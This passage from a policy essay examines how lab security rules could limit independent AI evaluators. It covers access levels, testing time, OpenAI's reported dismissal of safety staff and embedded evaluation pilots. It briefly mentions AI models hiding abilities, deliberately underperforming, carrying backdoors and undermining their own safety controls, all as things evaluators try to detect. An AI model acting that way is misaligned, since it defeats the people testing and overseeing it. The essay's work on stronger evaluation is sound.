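Data suppliers and labs largely share the goal of a better model, but an evaluator might conclude that a lab's model is dangerous or that its public claims about the model are wrong. Security rules usually let a customer vet a supplier's staff, limit what they see and cut off their access. A lab could use the same powers to keep out an evaluator it found inconvenient, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security was the real reason.

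Evaluators have good reasons to want more than a chat window. Charnock and colleagues explain that testing through questions and answers covers only a tiny part of what users might type, and that it is unreliable for finding backdoors. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If the evaluator can see the probability of each word, a single pass may be enough. An answer made up of three words with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 has a probability of

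0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. The evaluator still has to guess which answer to look for. Further training can bring out abilities that a model normally hides, and access to its internals can sometimes reveal whether it is deliberately underperforming.

Evaluators need time as well. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests, but evaluators often get far less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only obvious problems.

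Evaluators may also need information that would be dangerous if it leaked. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes exact details of the safety filters, the proportions of different material in the training data, and the contractors that supplied the data. An evaluator with all this would have a list of the lab's other suppliers, which would be very useful to someone planning to attack those suppliers.

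*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should go further and examine the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs and says the top two are not yet feasible. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that also tests models. These organisations would benefit from more access, though that doesn't make the argument any less sound.

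### How strict rules could reduce testing

Small evaluators might be unable to meet strict rules. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules on classified and defence information a significant barrier to government work, and that some have given up such work. Evaluators are often about that size. If one that specialises in deceptive models closed, few others could replace it.

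Delay could harm independent testing as much as expense. If vetting an evaluator's staff took two months and the lab offered access only a week before release, the evaluator could not begin testing in time. Vetting would have to happen in advance and stay valid for later models.

Rules could also give labs a reason to refuse evaluators altogether. Charnock and colleagues note that labs often invite outside testers without being legally required to, so they can usually stop. Suppose an evaluator has a 2% chance of leaking something in a year, and the lab would be fined $3 million for a leak. The fine adds an average of $60,000 a year to the cost of using the evaluator, which is little for a large lab. If the leak itself would cost the lab $50 million, the lab already faces an average loss of $1 million a year. A fine of this size should therefore do little to discourage a lab that wants outside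 testing, and would mainly give labs that don't want it a respectable excuse to refuse.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that involved outside evaluators. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine internal records for a report on the incident, and Korbak was their technical contact.

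The dismissals became public on 1 October, when OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three replied in an open letter a week later. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR.

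NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the other two accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and said she could not get the IT department to remove that access.

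OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not published the details. METR declined to comment.

Without those details, nobody outside can tell who is right. Balesni may have shared something he considered harmless and OpenAI considered secret. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI may also have had good grounds that it cannot reveal without exposing more information. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, so evaluators learn less from them.

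The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside evaluators. In November it announced a pilot that included METR, so it did not end the relationship, but whether it limited outside auditors' access is more debatable.

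### Bringing evaluators inside

A lab can protect its secrets and still allow independent testing by having evaluators work on site. Their notes and the model stay on the lab's systems, where the lab can log who opens what. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes such a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The pilot's protocols cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

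According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

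Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the evaluators' access is very narrow. She said only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

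OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

Some of these limits make sense for security. A company's Slack contains much that is unrelated to model safety, and a stolen evaluator's login would expose all of it. But employees also use Slack to discuss the problems an evaluator most needs to hear about. A compromise would be to let evaluators request searches on a topic, have somebody outside the team under review run them, and keep a record of every refusal. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which an AI system summarises or analyses material too sensitive to share directly.

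On-site work also makes evaluators more dependent on the lab, which can see what they look at and decide whom they meet. Apollo obtained one useful protection, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then judge a favourable report by what the evaluators could see. A law could give every evaluator that right with almost no harm to security, because the evaluator would describe only what it could not examine.

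However, running the tests in-house doesn't make them safe, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A hacking test needs careful isolation wherever it runs.

### Matching the safeguards to the access

Most evaluations don't need the strictest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think labs could already give evaluators grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals) without significant security risk. Evaluators would work through an API, using temporary accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what the task requires. The lab would log their activity. Nondisclosure agreements and agreed rules for each test would cover what software cannot control.

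For deeper access, Charnock and colleagues suggest reading rooms, escorts and staff screening, all of which other industries use. They admit that labs may lack people with the experience or time to run them. Some technical alternatives are also awkward. For example, secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that let outsiders analyse data without seeing it, require everyone involved to be online at once.

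A rule for evaluators could follow the same pattern. A small team that only prompts a model with its normal filters on would need little more than good passwords. A team with a helpful-only model would need vetted staff and live monitoring, and one that studied a model's internals might have to do so at the lab. Evaluators would then pay for strict security only when they wanted sensitive access, and critics with little money could still do useful work.

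The government could also vet each team of evaluators once and require every lab to accept the result. A lab would then have to give a specific reason to reject a cleared team as a security risk. Mitch and colleagues suggest opening government vetting programmes to labs, and evaluators could use them too. But American security clearances normally go only to citizens, which would exclude most of the experts at the UK AI Security Institute. The government could also withhold clearance from evaluators whose findings it disliked, so evaluators would need a right to appeal refusals.

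Brundage and colleagues would put much of this power in a separate nonprofit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving to or from a lab, and work on standard terms so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose that an organisation without the expertise for an audit use subcontractors or join a consortium. That would create more fourth parties, so the accreditation would have to cover them too.

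Labs could also accept one shared security audit of each evaluator, as they could for other suppliers. A common standard would save work and help expose unfair refusals. If four labs accepted an evaluator's security and a fifth did not, the fifth would have to explain what was different.

These replies work best alongside a duty to allow testing. A law that only punishes leaks encourages labs to restrict access. If the same law also required labs to admit accredited evaluators for at least 20 working days, a lab could not comply by keeping everyone out.

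### Trials that could settle the matter

Counting breaches would be a slow way to find out whether rules improve supplier security, because breaches are rare. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 3% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a regulator would need to follow about 770 suppliers under the rule and 770 without it for a year, and there may not be that many suppliers.

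Test attacks would give an answer much sooner. If authorised hackers could get into 60% of suppliers without the rule and 30% of those with it, about 42 suppliers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A regulator could randomly assign suppliers to comply in either the first or second year, then have the same team attack both groups just before the second group's deadline. If the success rates were nearly equal, the rule would be adding paperwork but little security.

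Labs could record every request from an evaluator, how much access they gave and for how long, and their reasons for any full or partial refusal. A regulator could then compare the records from before and after a rule took effect to see how much it restricts independent testing. If refusals on security grounds rose sharply while evaluators did well in the test attacks, labs would probably be using the rule as an excuse to deny access.

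A lab could also compare kinds of access directly by training a small model with 20 hidden faults and randomly assigning evaluators to work remotely for a week, remotely for a month, or on-site for a month. Another team could try to smuggle out a marked file under each arrangement. If the on-site evaluators found nearly as many faults as the best remote group and the file rarely got out, there would be little reason to let sensitive material leave the building. If they found only half as many, strict security would be keeping independent testers from finding many of the faults the public relies on them to find.
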